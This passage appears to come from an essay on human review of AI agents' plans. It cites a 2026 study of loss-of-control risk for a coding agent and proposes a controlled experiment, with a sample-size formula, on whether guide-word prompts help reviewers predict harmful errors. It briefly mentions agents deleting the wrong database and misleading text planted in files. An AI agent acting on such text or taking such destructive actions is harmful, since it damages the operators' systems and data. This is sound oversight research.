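The team should also record what it doesn't know. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three safety methods to a coding agent inside an AI company. It takes each method as far as public information allows, then specifies what the company would have to disclose for the analysis to continue. A review team can likewise ask whoever runs the server for the information it needs to fill the empty cells in its worksheet.

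Experience may become scarcer as agents take over more of the work. After five years of automated moves, the senior person on the team might never have restored a database by hand. Regular practice would preserve some of that skill, which the company would also need if an agent deleted the wrong database.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether guide words help people review agents' plans. Guiochet had no control group, while Qi and colleagues and Chambers only illustrate their methods with examples. A suitable experiment could work like this:

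1. Agents from several developers write plans for 40 jobs on a test system, such as moving a database, issuing refunds or clearing old files.
2. The researchers run each plan 20 times with ordinary disturbances, including lost replies, other users' changes and misleading text in files. They record every harmful result.
3. Reviewers who have not seen the runs join one of four groups at random. The groups get no prompts, the two phrases, the eight original guide words or all thirteen prompts, and the same amount of time.
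4. The researchers count how many of the harmful errors each reviewer predicted. Judges who don't know the groups decide which of the other predictions were credible.
5. The researchers apply each group's recommendations and run the plans again.

Giving reviewers equal time matters because a reviewer with thirteen prompts then has less time for each one and might do worse than a reviewer with two. The repeat runs matter because a reviewer can predict an error correctly and still recommend a useless safeguard.

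The number of reviewers needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s ÷ d)²,

where s is the standard deviation of reviewers' scores and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level. If s is 15 percentage points and d is 10, each group needs about 36 people, or 144 in all. The value of s is a guess, so a small pilot should come first.

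Reviewers should also note which prompt led to each prediction, so that researchers can drop prompts that find nothing. If the two phrases prevented as much harm as all thirteen prompts, companies should use the two phrases.
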